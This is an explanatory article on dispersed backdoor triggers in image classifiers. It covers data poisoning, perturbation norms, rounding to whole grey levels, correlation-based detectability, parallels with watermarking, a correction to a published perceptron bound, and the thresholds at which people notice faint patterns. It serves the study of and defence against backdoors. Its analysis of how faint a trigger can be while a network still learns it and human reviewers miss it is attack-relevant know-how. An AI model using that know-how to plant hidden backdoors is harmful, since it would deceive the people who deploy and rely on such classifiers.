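# Image triggers spread thinly over many pixels, and how image resolution affects them

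## What is a hidden trigger, and how is a small change to an image measured?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "dog" or "stop sign". Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks trained on thousands or millions of labelled examples. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in such a network during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A network with a backdoor labels ordinary pictures about as accurately as one without, but it gives pictures containing the trigger the label that the attacker chose.

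The first triggers were easy to see, like a bright square in the corner of a photograph. A trigger like this, which changes a few neighbouring pixels by a large amount, is called a patch trigger. Researchers have since moved towards subtler designs. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) lists several, including blended patterns, changes to an image's frequency content and triggers that differ from input to input. A dispersed trigger, another of these later designs, changes most pixels of the image by a small amount each. In *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) described one that raises or lowers colour values by the same few steps of brightness, following a fixed random pattern. They also argued, from a simple mathematical model, that such a trigger gets stronger as image resolution rises.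 Judging that claim requires specifying how a "small" change is measured, because the usual measures diverge as the image gets larger.

### A picture as a list of numbers

A computer stores a colour picture as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Each is a whole number from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum), and one step on this scale is called a grey level. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) write a colour picture of height h and width w as a list of 3hw numbers, because the networks they study act on the raw pixel values. The length of that list is called the input dimension.

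Two image sizes matter most here. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each one is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Networks for more detailed photographs often take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The larger image is 7 times as wide and 7 times as high, so its list is 49 times as long. Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 for the small size and Belgian traffic signs for the large one.

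The input dimension is the number of values that describe an image, and it can increase without adding detail. In *SoK*, a systematic study of patch triggers, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 to 128 by 128 pixels before training on them. This made the list of values 16 times as long but added no detail to the photographs. An attacker who adds a trigger after such an enlargement can still use all the extra pixels.

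### How poisoned images plant a backdoor

Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels on the training images. The network will use any pattern that helps it match them, and data poisoning exploits this. The attacker copies some training images, adds the trigger to the copies, usually changes their labels to a chosen class, and mixes them in with the rest. To fit this training set, the network has to learn both the ordinary task and the rule that the trigger means the chosen class. The share of poisoned images is called the poisoning rate. Abad and colleagues explain that a low rate leaves the ordinary task almost undisturbed but makes the backdoor harder to embed, while a high rate makes the backdoor easier to embed but disturbs the ordinary task more.

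NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits the first attack of this kind to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. A second group published a version with a blended trigger at about the same time. Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which was always dark in the clean images, so the trigger could not appear by accident. They ran 90 separate attacks, one for every way of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give digits with the trigger the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. In networks trained on a related attack, which raised every digit's label by one, they found first-layer filters that served only to detect the trigger.

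Their second case was road signs. The network classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when a trigger about the size of a Post-it note was at the bottom of the sign. Its average accuracy on clean signs stayed close to that of a normally trained network. They also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

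The field still reports results using those two kinds of figure, one for triggered images and one for clean ones. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack success rate as the probability that an image with the trigger receives the attacker's label, and clean accuracy as the probability that an unaltered test image receives the correct one. A backdoor needs a high attack success rate with little loss of clean accuracy, so a buyer who tests the network only on clean images will see nothing wrong.

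Someone who supplies training data could plant a hidden trigger. Abad and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter a small part of the training set and its labels but knows nothing about the network or the training method. They consider this realistic because large image collections are crowdsourced. The firm that trains the network could also plant one. Gu and colleagues consider a customer who outsources the training and checks the finished network's accuracy on images held in reserve. Wang and colleagues assume a similar setting, where the threat is a rogue employee or a compromised server at a cloud provider. The trigger could also come with a ready-made network that the victim downloads and adapts. In the BadNets experiments, a backdoor planted in a classifier of American traffic signs partly survived retraining on Swedish signs. Accuracy after retraining was 74.9% on clean Swedish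 signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

A hired trainer is a stronger attacker than a data supplier. In some of their digit attacks, Gu and colleagues had to change the training settings before training would converge. A hired trainer can do that, and can also discard a failed attempt and start again. A data supplier has to hope that the model will learn the trigger under the victim's training settings. The supplier is weaker still if someone else assigns the labels, because the poisoned images must then keep their correct ones. NIST notes that these "clean-label" attacks typically need more poisoned samples.

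### Triggers and adversarial examples

A faint trigger looks much like an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly to fool a network that has no planted backdoor. The standard way to make an adversarial example is to take a trained network, work out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value pushes the output towards a wrong label, and change the pixels accordingly. The resulting pattern depends on that network and usually on that one picture. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose the pattern first, even at random, and training then teaches the network to respond to it. *NCCR* (2025) notes that an adversarial attack leaves the network's weights unchanged, whereas a backdoor attack alters them through the training set.

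The attacks also require different access. An adversarial example requires control of the input at the time of use. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data, since the attacker has to plant the pattern and later present it.

Gu and colleagues described adversarial examples as "bugs in non-malicious models" and expected backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs were fixed. They reasoned that neural networks are meant to recognise properties of inputs and treat inputs with those properties specially. A backdoored classifier does its normal job with one extra category. This seems right, but it does not settle how faint the property can be before the network fails to learn it during training.

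The distinction between triggers and adversarial perturbations is not always sharp. A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed pattern that fools a network on many different pictures. It behaves rather like a trigger, but the attacker computes it from a network or its architecture, and no one has trained the network to respond to it. Abbasi and colleagues describe a hybrid attack that requires both a poisoned network and a specially computed perturbation. The distinction matters for image size because evidence that larger inputs make unpoisoned networks easier to fool concerns what those networks happen to compute, and it may not apply to a pattern that a network has been trained to detect.

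### Measuring the size of a change

Subtract the original list of numbers from the altered one and the result is a list of changes, d₁ to dₙ, where n is the input dimension. There are several ways to boil this list down to one figure:

- The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares, √(d₁² + … + dₙ²). It measures the total change, and Carlini and Wagner point out that it can stay small even when many pixels each change a little.
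- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change in the list, whatever the other values do. Setting a limit on it gives every value the same allowance. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) names 8 grey levels as a common limit in work on adversarial examples.
- The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared changes, which is the square of the L2 norm divided by n.

Many papers first divide pixel values by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1. A change of eight grey levels then becomes about 0.031. A reader who confuses the two scales will get the norms wrong by a factor of 255 and the MSE wrong by a factor of about 65,000.

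For a dispersed trigger that moves every value by exactly m grey levels, up or down, the formulas become very simple. The L-infinity norm is m, the MSE is m², and the L2 norm is m√n. The square root of n is about 55.4 for the small image and 388 for the large one. (On real pictures the figures can come out a little lower, because a value already at 255 cannot go up and a value at 0 cannot go down.)

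Raising every colour value in a 4 by 4 pixel patch by 112 grey levels turns a mid-grey nearly white. This changes 48 numbers and gives an L2 norm of 112 × √48, or about 776 grey levels. A pattern dispersed over every pixel with the same L2 norm has an amplitude of 14 grey levels on a 32 by 32 image and only 2 on a 224 by 224 image.

| Image size | Change | Values changed | L2 norm | L-infinity norm | MSE |
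|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 4 × 4 patch, +112 | 48 | 776 | 112 | 196 |
| 32 × 32 | whole image, ±14 | 3,072 | 776 | 14 | 196 |
| 224 × 224 | 4 × 4 patch, +112 | 48 | 776 | 112 | 4 |
| 224 × 224 | whole image, ±2 | 150,528 | 776 | 2 | 4 |

(Norms are in grey levels and the MSE in squared grey levels.)

At either image size, the patch and the dispersed pattern have the same L2 norm and the same MSE. Only the L-infinity norm distinguishes the patch, a bright white square, from the dispersed pattern, a faint texture. From the smaller size to the larger, the dispersed pattern's amplitude falls by a factor of 7 and its MSE by a factor of 49, while its L2 norm stays the same.

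This arithmetic underlies the idea that large images give an attacker more room, but the result depends on whether the patch keeps its size in pixels or its share of the image. A 4 by 4 patch covers 1/64 of the small image but a far smaller share of the large one. If the patch grows with the image, to 28 by 28 pixels, it again covers 1/64 of the area, its L2 norm is 7 times as large, and the dispersed pattern with the same L2 norm again has an amplitude of 14. Two changes with equal L2 norms can also affect the network differently, because the effect depends on how the network sums over the pixels.

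None of these figures was designed to measure what a person sees, and Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measure of this type matches human judgement perfectly. Papers on triggers therefore often add two scores. SSIM (structural similarity) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images in small windows, and identical images score 1. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a trained network and measures how far the network's internal responses to them differ, so identical images score 0. Both are general-purpose scores and also have limits as evidence of what people see.

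### Whole grey levels

The formulas above allow any amplitude, but common image formats such as PNG and JPG store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that an attacker using these formats has to round, which can be enough to make the network's answer correct again. If the original picture consists of whole numbers and a pattern changes each of them by less than half a grey level, rounding to the nearest whole number restores the original picture exactly. *DMS* (2024) also mentions always rounding up and cutting off the decimals, but all of these conventions lose part of the intended change.

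In the comparison above, a fainter patch of +24 grey levels would match a dispersed pattern of ±3 on the small image. On the large image it would match a pattern of only ±0.43, which is lost when the file is saved because pixel values are rounded to whole numbers. Resizing a photograph produces fractional values, however, and if an attacker adds a weak pattern before they are rounded, some of them will round differently and a trace of the pattern will survive.

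*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) works out how rounding affects the size of a perturbation. When the changes are large compared with one grey level, the rounding errors spread evenly between minus half a level and plus half a level, so their mean square is 1/12 of a squared grey level, or an MSE of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ on the 0 to 1 scale. A pattern of ±1 grey level has an MSE 12 times as large, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The formula fails for very small changes, because rounding mostly cancels them instead of adding noise. For colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, Zhang and colleagues calculated that almost none of a perturbation survives rounding if its L2 norm starts below 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale, which is roughly a twentieth of a grey level per value.

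This problem arises in attack research. Without rounding, the best attack in their experiments fooled a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with changes whose L2 norm averaged 0.16, or about 0.08 of a grey level per value. They object to counting such results without rounding, because an attacker has to publish a deceptive picture in bytes, which hold only whole grey levels. Wang and colleagues' formula has the same problem. For their 224 by 224 traffic signs, it gives a minimum amplitude of 0.12 grey levels, which is less than the one-level step a byte can store. They used an amplitude of 3 in their experiments.

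A change of one whole level survives, and it can be enough for an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner got Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, to mislabel pictures by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. For a dispersed trigger of uniform strength on a picture already in whole numbers, the smallest change a file can store is ±1, whether the picture is 32 by 32 or 224 by 224.

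## How can thousands of tiny changes add up to a strong signal?

Changing one pixel value by three or four grey levels gives a classifier almost no information, because ordinary pictures differ by far more at that pixel. But each unit in a neural network's first layer multiplies many pixel values by weights and adds up the results. In the simplest networks, this sum covers the whole picture. In convolutional networks, the usual kind for photographs, it covers a small window, and later layers combine the windows. Dispersed triggers rely on the fact that many small changes can add up in such a sum.

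### Adding up the changes

Suppose a trigger changes M pixel values, raising some by m grey levels and lowering the others by m. A detector can give each raised value a weight of +1 and each lowered value a weight of −1, then add up the weighted values. Each raised value increases the sum by m, and so does each lowered value, because its change of −m is multiplied by −1. The changes therefore don't cancel, and the trigger adds exactly mM to the total.

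The picture also contributes to the sum, but its content is unrelated to the signs. About half its values are added and half are subtracted, so most of the total cancels. The remainder typically grows as the square root of the number of values, like the gap between heads and tails in a long run of coin tosses. If the pattern has equal numbers of plus and minus signs, and the pixel values vary independently with standard deviation σ, the picture's contribution has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ√M.

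Dividing the trigger's contribution by this spread gives the detectability:

d′ = mM / (σ√M) = m√M / σ

If pixel values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 255, σ is 255/√12, or about 73.6 grey levels. A change of 4 grey levels to a single value then gives a d′ of only 0.05. Over the 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour picture, the same change adds 12,288 to the sum, which has a spread of about 4,080, so d′ is 3.0. Over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 picture, it adds 602,112 to a sum with a spread of about 28,600, so d′ is 21. The larger picture has 49 times as many values, which multiplies the signal by 49 but the noise by only 7.

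The quantity m√M is also the trigger's L2 norm, so d′ is the L2 norm divided by σ. For this detector and independent pixels, d′ therefore depends on the trigger only through its L2 norm. The patch and the dispersed patterns compared earlier all had an L2 norm of 776 grey levels, so they would all have a d′ of about 10.5. A larger picture lets the attacker spread a trigger with a given L2 norm more thinly, but does not make it easier to detect.

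### The same method in watermarking

Engineers were hiding faint patterns in pictures long before anyone planted a backdoor. A digital watermark is a hidden mark in a picture, recording or film that can show who owns it or help trace an illegal copy. Researchers generally treat *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia* (Cox, Kilian and colleagues, 1997) as the founding paper of the spread-spectrum approach. The name comes from radio, where a transmitter spreads a weak signal over a wide band of frequencies and a receiver that knows the spreading code recombines it. *On the reliability of detecting electronic watermarks in digital images* (1998) explicitly compares the picture to strong radio interference, with the chance of an error depending on the ratio of the watermark's power to the picture's.

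Langelaar, Setyawan and Lagendijk (2000), in *A State-of-the-Art Overview*, describe the most basic version. A secret key generates a random-looking pattern, which the owner multiplies by a small number and adds to the brightness of the pixels. A detector with the same key then correlates the picture with the pattern. The paper shows that if the pattern has equal numbers of +1s and −1s, the correlation per pixel is half the difference between the mean brightness of the +1 pixels and that of the −1 pixels. In an unmarked picture, two large random sets of pixels have nearly the same mean. The watermark raises the mean of the +1 pixels and lowers that of the −1 pixels. The more pixels each mean covers, the less it varies by chance, following the same square-root rule.

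Langelaar and colleagues demonstrated this on Lena, a standard test photograph. They added a pattern generated from one random seed, then correlated the picture with patterns from a range of seeds. Only the pattern they had added gave a high correlation. Someone without the pattern cannot run this test, and testing for a secret trigger this way also requires having its pattern.

Larger images can carry more hidden information, and a trigger needs only one bit, because it is either present or absent. Langelaar and colleagues estimate that the 512 by 512 Lena image could carry about 50 bits at an amplitude of 1 grey level, 200 at an amplitude of 2 and 500 at an amplitude of 3. An amplitude of 1 therefore requires roughly 5,200 pixels per bit. At that rate, a 32 by 32 image, with 1,024 pixels, is too small for even one bit, while a 224 by 224 image, with 50,176, could carry nine or ten. These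 figures are only a rough guide, because they include a safety margin and concern the brightness of a single photograph. The scaling applies more generally. The number of pixels needed per bit rises with the square of σ/m, so halving the amplitude m requires four times as many pixels.

They also tested the effect of area directly. They hid strings of bits in a picture at an amplitude of 2, compressed it as a JPEG, and counted the bits the detector misread. Enlarging the area for each bit, in steps from 8 by 8 to 128 by 128 pixels, made the watermark much more robust.

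A watermark's owner gives the detector the pattern, whereas a backdoored network has to learn suitable weights from poisoned examples alone. The watermarking results therefore show that the information is in the image, but not whether a network will learn to use it during training.

### The perceptron calculation

Wang and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate how strong a dispersed trigger must be. They modelled the network as a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, which computes one weighted sum, adds a constant called the bias, and gives a yes or no answer according to whether the result is positive. Their derivation runs as follows:

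1. Set the weights equal to the trigger, so that each weight is +m or −m. The trigger then adds m²M to the sum. (This is m times the figure above because the weights are m times as large. The noise grows by the same factor.)
2. Set the bias to −m²M/2, which puts the dividing line halfway between the average result for a clean picture and the average result for a picture with the trigger.
3. Assume that the pixel values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 255. The variance of the picture's contribution is then m²MC, where C is the square of the mean pixel value plus its variance: 127.5² + 255²/12 = 21,675.
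4. Treat the sum as normally distributed, as is reasonable for a sum of thousands of independent terms. The distance from either average to the dividing line is then (m/2)√(M/C) standard deviations.

The result is:

success rate = 1 − Q((m/2)√(M/C))

Q(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than z standard deviations. Because the dividing line is halfway, the same expression gives the share of clean pictures that the perceptron correctly does not flag.

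A success rate of 99.9% requires a distance of 3.09 standard deviations, so m must be at least 2 × 3.09 × √(C/M). (The paper uses the inverse of Q at 99.9%, which would make the amplitude negative; the correct value is 0.1%.) For a trigger that covers the whole image, the minimum amplitude is 16.4 grey levels at 32 by 32 and 2.3 at 224 by 224. Before rounding, the ratio is exactly 7, the square root of 49, because the larger image has 49 times as many pixels. Only M differs between the two sizes, so the ratio does not depend on C or on the success rate the attacker wants.

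An attacker could place the line somewhere other than halfway. The condition above requires a gap of 6.18 standard deviations between clean and triggered pictures, 3.09 on each side of the line. If the attacker accepts that 2% of clean pictures will set off the backdoor, the clean side needs only 2.05, which lowers the required amplitude by about 17%. This modest reduction is the same at both sizes.

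Wang and colleagues' minimum amplitude is a lower bound only for detectors whose weights copy the trigger. They call it a lower bound because the perceptron's weights serve only to recognise the trigger, but weights that also account for how pictures vary can detect a trigger with a smaller amplitude, as watermarking engineers found. A convolutional network may need a larger amplitude. A perceptron has a separate weight for every pixel value, while a convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position, so it cannot simply store a copy of a large random pattern.

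### Average brightness

The square of the mean pixel value accounts for three-quarters of C, or 16,256 out of 21,675. This term enters because Wang and colleagues treat the signs of the pattern as random. If a coin toss decides each sign, one sign will usually outnumber the other by roughly √M, or about 55 for the small image. With a mean pixel value of 127.5, this surplus shifts the sum by about 7,000, more than the spread of 4,080 from pixel-to-pixel variation.

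However, the attacker fixes the pattern before training, so its surplus of plus or minus signs is the same for every picture. If all pictures had the same average brightness, the shift would be constant and the bias could cancel it. Real pictures vary in brightness, so some of the shift varies too, but a pattern with equal numbers of plus and minus signs has no surplus. Linnartz, Kalker and colleagues (1998), in *Modelling the false alarm and missed detection rate for electronic watermarks*, found that even a small leftover average in a watermark can noticeably affect a detector's reliability.

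With a balanced pattern, the variance of the pixel values, 5,419, replaces C. This is a quarter of 21,675, so the required amplitude halves, to 8.2 grey levels at 32 by 32 and 1.2 at 224 by 224. The watermarking formula that Langelaar and colleagues report supports this correction. It was derived for a model in which neighbouring pixels are related, and it contains the image's variance but not its squared mean. It gives the same amplitudes when the threshold lies halfway.

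An amplitude of 1.2 is close to the smallest change an image file can store. In this model, a balanced pattern of ±1 grey level succeeds 99.6% of the time over a 224 by 224 picture and 65% of the time over a 32 by 32 picture, compared with 50% for guessing.

The assumption that pixel values are uniform matters less for photographs. Pictures with low contrast have a smaller σ, and the required amplitude falls in proportion. The assumption fails badly for MNIST digits because most of each image is already pure black, so the "minus" half of the pattern is clipped across the background, which removes about half of the signal there. Clipping is minor on photographs. With uniform pixel values, it removes about 3% of the signal at an amplitude of 16 and less than 1% at an amplitude of 2.3.

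### Pixels that resemble their neighbours

The least realistic assumption is that pixels are independent. In a photograph, a pixel in a blue sky almost always has blue neighbours. The cancellation that keeps the noise down to σ√M mostly survives this correlation if the pattern's signs vary at random from pixel to pixel. The variance of the picture's contribution is a sum over all pairs of pixels, with each pair's covariance multiplied by the product of its two signs. For different pixels, this product is equally likely to be positive or negative, so those terms tend to cancel. On average over such patterns, the variance is still σ²M.

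The resemblance between neighbouring pixels can even help the detector. If the detector can predict a pixel's value from its neighbours, it can subtract the prediction and look for the trigger in what is left. A black-and-white photograph stored in colour is an extreme case. Its red, green and blue values are equal at every pixel, so subtracting green from red leaves zero everywhere. If a trigger changes the channels independently, the same subtraction removes the picture and leaves only the trigger.

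For ordinary photographs, Langelaar and colleagues recommend applying a filter before correlation that multiplies each pixel by 5 and subtracts half of each of its eight neighbours. This leaves flat areas unchanged, since 5 − 8 × ½ = 1, but makes a trigger with random signs about five times as strong, because its neighbouring values are uncorrelated. In their test on a watermark of amplitude 2 with 32 by 32 pixels per bit, the detector misread far fewer bits after JPEG compression when the filter was used. The filter helps only because neighbouring pixels in real photographs are correlated. If they were independent, it would multiply the noise by √27, or about 5.2, slightly more than it multiplies the signal.

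Others reached the same conclusion in different ways. *Improved watermark detection reliability using filtering before correlation* analyses the gain with a model from communication theory. Cvejic and Seppanen (2002), working on audio, point out that correlation is the best method only if the host signal resembles white noise, where each sample is unrelated to the others. Because music does not, they first remove its predictable part, a step called whitening. *On the Design of a Watermarking System*, by Pfitzmann, Linnartz and colleagues (2000), includes among its new results a detector that combines whitening with correlation.

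Let t be the trigger, written as a column of numbers, and let Σ be the table of covariances between all pairs of pixel values. In general, the best weights for a weighted sum are Σ⁻¹t, and they give d′ = √(tᵀΣ⁻¹t). If the pixels are independent, d′ reduces to m√M/σ. If they are correlated, the weights emphasise the kinds of variation that are rare in real pictures, and fine random texture is rarer than smooth shading.

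For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the correlation between pixels in a 32 by 32 picture is 0.95 for adjacent pixels and falls off steadily with distance. Langelaar and colleagues' filter makes the signal 5 times as large and the noise only about 1.6 times as large, so the required amplitude drops from 8.2 to 2.6 grey levels. In a 224 by 224 picture of the same scene, adjacent pixels are seven times closer together in the scene, which raises their correlation to about 0.993. The filter then lowers the required amplitude from 1.2 to about 0.26 grey levels.

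| Assumptions | Amplitude needed at 32 × 32 | Amplitude needed at 224 × 224 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' formula (random signs, independent pixels) | 16.4 | 2.3 | 7 |
| Balanced pattern, independent pixels | 8.2 | 1.2 | 7 |
| Balanced pattern, related pixels, filter before correlation | 2.6 | 0.26 | 10 |

(Amplitudes are in grey levels, for a success rate of 99.9%. The last row depends on the assumed correlations.)

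The larger picture now has a tenfold advantage, so the advantage is not always √49. The extra advantage is fragile because this model photograph contains no camera noise or fine texture, such as grass or fabric, and the filter would amplify both along with the trigger. Also, 0.26 is well below one level, the smallest step possible when pixel values are rounded to whole numbers.

### Does repeating the pattern save anything?

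In their experiments, Wang and colleagues stretched each random sign over a square block of pixels, instead of giving every pixel its own, and mirrored the pattern from left to right so that the trigger would survive blurring and flipping. If a block is R pixels wide and high, each random sign controls B = 2R² values, counting its mirror image. They claim in Equation 10 that this also reduces the required amplitude by a further factor of √B. The factor is 5.7 for their CIFAR-10 trigger, where R is 4, and 19.8 for their traffic signs, where R is 14. This is how they get a minimum amplitude of 0.12 grey levels for the signs.

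This reference's own calculation suggests that the saving comes from a mistake. Equation 10 treats the B values as one large value, calculates how strong a trigger of M/B such values would have to be, and then divides that strength equally among the B pixels. This adds together the trigger's B contributions but counts the image noise of only one pixel. If the pixels are independent, as the paper assumes, the sum of B pixel values has a standard deviation of σ√B, not σ.

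With the missing noise restored, each block contributes a signal of Bm against a spread of σ√B, and there are M/B blocks:

d′ = (Bm / (σ√B)) × √(M/B) = m√M / σ

B drops out, leaving the formula for a pattern without repetition. This makes sense because, if the pixels are independent, the picture's contribution is a sum of M independent terms, and rearranging the plus and minus signs among them does not change its spread.

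The correction affects the comparison between image sizes. The table lists the published minimum amplitudes alongside those the formula gives without the repetition factor.

| Images | Values changed (M) | Published minimum | Without the repetition factor | The same, balanced pattern | Amplitude used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 576 | 5.94 | 37.9 | 19.0 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,325 | 2.94 | 18.9 | 9.4 | 4 |
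| Belgian traffic signs | 124,848 | 0.12 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 3 |

(M is smaller than the full image because Wang and colleagues left the margins unchanged. Equation 10 itself gives figures slightly above the published ones, 6.7, 3.3 and 0.13, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

The published minimum is about 25 times lower for the traffic signs than for CIFAR-10. The number of pixels accounts for a factor of only 7.3. The remaining factor of 3.5 comes from the wider blocks on the larger images, so it depends on the step that does not hold.

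After the correction, the 3 grey levels chosen for the traffic signs are barely above the minimum of 2.6, rather than 25 times the minimum as they first seemed. The 4 grey levels chosen for CIFAR-10 are well below even the balanced figure of 9.4. Plain correlation with a balanced pattern would succeed about 91% of the time on CIFAR-10, yet Wang and colleagues' trained network reached 95 to 98%. The network evidently detected the pattern better than the perceptron in their analysis would, perhaps by suppressing smooth image content.

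On real photographs, repeating the same value across a block of pixels probably makes the pattern harder to detect. Pixels within a block tend to be bright or dark together, so adding them up removes less noise than if they varied independently. If all the pixels in a block had the same brightness, plain correlation would need an amplitude R times as high as for a pattern that varies from pixel to pixel, which is 4 times for the CIFAR-10 trigger and 14 times for the traffic signs. Photographs fall somewhere between that case and full independence. Linnartz and colleagues likewise found that how reliably a watermark is detected depends strongly on how similar its neighbouring values are. Filtering also helps less with blocks, because each block is itself a small smooth area. Langelaar and colleagues' filter makes a pixel-by-pixel pattern 5 times as strong but a pattern of 14-pixel blocks only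 about 1.4 times as strong, although a filter designed for wider blocks would do better.

Enlarging a finished picture is the limiting case, where the extra pixels don't make the trigger any easier to detect. If an attacker adds a trigger to a 32 by 32 picture and then enlarges the result to 224 by 224 by copying each pixel into a 7 by 7 block, the trigger's contribution to the sum and the picture's both grow 49-fold. Only a finer pattern, with signs that vary within those blocks, benefits from the extra pixels.

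## When do people fail to notice the change?

The detectors in the last section correlate a picture with a known trigger pattern. A person looking at a poisoned picture does not know the pattern and can only notice that something looks wrong. The chance of noticing depends on the trigger's amplitude, how large its details appear to the eye, and the picture they lie over.

### Contrast thresholds

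Vision scientists describe the strength of a faint pattern by its contrast. For stripes, the usual measure is (Lmax − Lmin) / (Lmax + Lmin), where Lmax and Lmin are the luminances (amounts of light) of the brightest and darkest parts. The contrast threshold is the contrast at which an observer answers correctly on a chosen share of trials. In *Grouping in object recognition*, the experimenters varied the contrast of letters over blocks of 40 trials to find the contrast at which observers identified 82% of the letters. Legge, Kersten and Burgess (1987), in *Contrast discrimination in noise*, set the threshold at a d′ of 1, which corresponds to about 76% correct in a choice between two displays.

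The chance of noticing a change falls gradually around the threshold, and people still notice some patterns below it. A reviewer who looks through a thousand poisoned images may therefore notice a trigger that most people would miss in a single image.

Visibility thresholds describe differences in light, so comparing an image change with them means converting grey levels to light output. On a typical screen, light output rises with roughly the 2.2nd power of the pixel value. Stripes of ±1 grey level around mid-grey therefore have a contrast of about 1.7%, and stripes of ±3 have about 5%. Legge and colleagues used 1% as a near-threshold contrast for smooth stripes shown briefly on a plain screen. A smooth pattern of ±1 grey level, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, may therefore be close to visible on a plain grey background.

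The threshold also depends on spatial frequency, measured in cycles per degree of the visual field. (One degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.) Campbell and Robson measured thresholds for stripes over a wide range of frequencies in *Application of fourier analysis to the visibility of gratings* (1968). According to Hanover College's *The Contrast Sensitivity Function*, contrast sensitivity, which is the inverse of the threshold, peaks at 4 to 6 cycles per degree and declines for both coarser and finer patterns, with the sharpness of a person's eyesight setting the limit at the fine end.

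Campbell and Robson also studied stripes with sharp edges. Such a pattern is a sum of smooth waves, and they found that its threshold depends, over much of the range, only on the strength of the lowest-frequency wave.

### Adding up over area

People can notice a trigger even if the change to each pixel is too small to see on its own, because human vision also adds up light over an area. Legge and colleagues define a pattern's energy, E, as its squared contrast summed over its area and, for a changing display, over time. In noise of density N, an ideal observer who knows the pattern has d′ = √(E/N), which is the detectability formula from the last section in different units.

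Enlarging a faint square from one pixel to 14 by 14 pixels multiplies its energy by 196. An observer who used all that energy could detect the square at one fourteenth of the contrast needed for a single pixel. A change too faint to see in one pixel may therefore be visible when neighbouring pixels change in the same direction.

Researchers measure how well people notice a change as an efficiency, which *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* defines as the squared ratio of human to ideal d′. Legge and colleagues report that Burgess and colleagues (1981) found an efficiency of 70%, or 84% of the ideal d′, for a small patch of stripes, two cycles wide, in still noise with unlimited viewing time. Burgess (1984) concluded in *Statistical Efficiency Of Perceptual Decisions* that people come very close to the theoretical limit on simple tasks.

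Efficiency drops for larger patterns. In flickering noise, Kersten found that efficiency peaked at 30% for a patch of stripes about one cycle wide and declined rapidly as the patch grew wider. People are good at adding up the signal across a compact, simple pattern they know in advance, but much worse at doing so across a large one.

A random trigger is about as unlike such a pattern as possible. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* uses the same ideal observer as the last section, a weighted sum of pixel values. To compute that sum for a 224 by 224 colour picture, a person would have to apply 150,528 weights from memory. Someone who does not know the pattern can notice only that the picture looks grainier than it should. A faint smooth pattern can therefore be visible when fine noise of the same amplitude is not, even though a matched detector may find both.

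### Hiding a pattern in texture

A faint trigger is also harder to see against a textured part of the picture, an effect known as masking. Allard, Faubert and Pelli, in *Using Noise to Characterize Vision*, illustrate masking with stripes on a noisy background. The contrast needed to see the stripes stays constant while the noise is too weak to see, then rises in proportion to the noise contrast.

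Legge and colleagues express this as E = (N + Neq) / J, where E is the energy needed for a d′ of 1, N is the noise in the image, Neq is the noise that would account for the observer's internal variability, and J is the observer's efficiency. Suppose the noise in a patch of gravel is nine times Neq. A trigger there needs ten times as much energy as on a blank wall, and therefore √10, or about 3.2, times as much contrast. A trigger just visible at ±1 on the wall would have to reach about ±3 on the gravel.

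Real texture has structure, and it masks a pattern most strongly when it resembles that pattern. Legge and colleagues cite earlier findings that when stripes are added to similar stripes, the smallest detectable increase in contrast grows roughly as the 0.6th power of the background contrast. Ten times the background contrast therefore raises the threshold about fourfold. Very faint background stripes instead make added stripes easier to detect.

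A fixed dispersed trigger covers the whole picture, so whether people notice it depends largely on the picture's plainest area. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives texture painted into a uniform sky as an example of a highly noticeable change. A trigger that is invisible in foliage could be visible in the sky above it or on the flat face of a road sign.

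### Resolution and display size

A stripe pattern needs at least two pixels per cycle, one light and one dark. If a picture is 10 degrees wide on the screen (about 11 cm, viewed from 61 cm away), its finest possible pattern has 1.6 cycles per degree at 32 pixels across and 11.2 at 224. The first is coarser than the patterns people see best, and the second is finer. Sensitivity falls in both directions, so we can't tell from these two numbers alone which trigger is harder to see.

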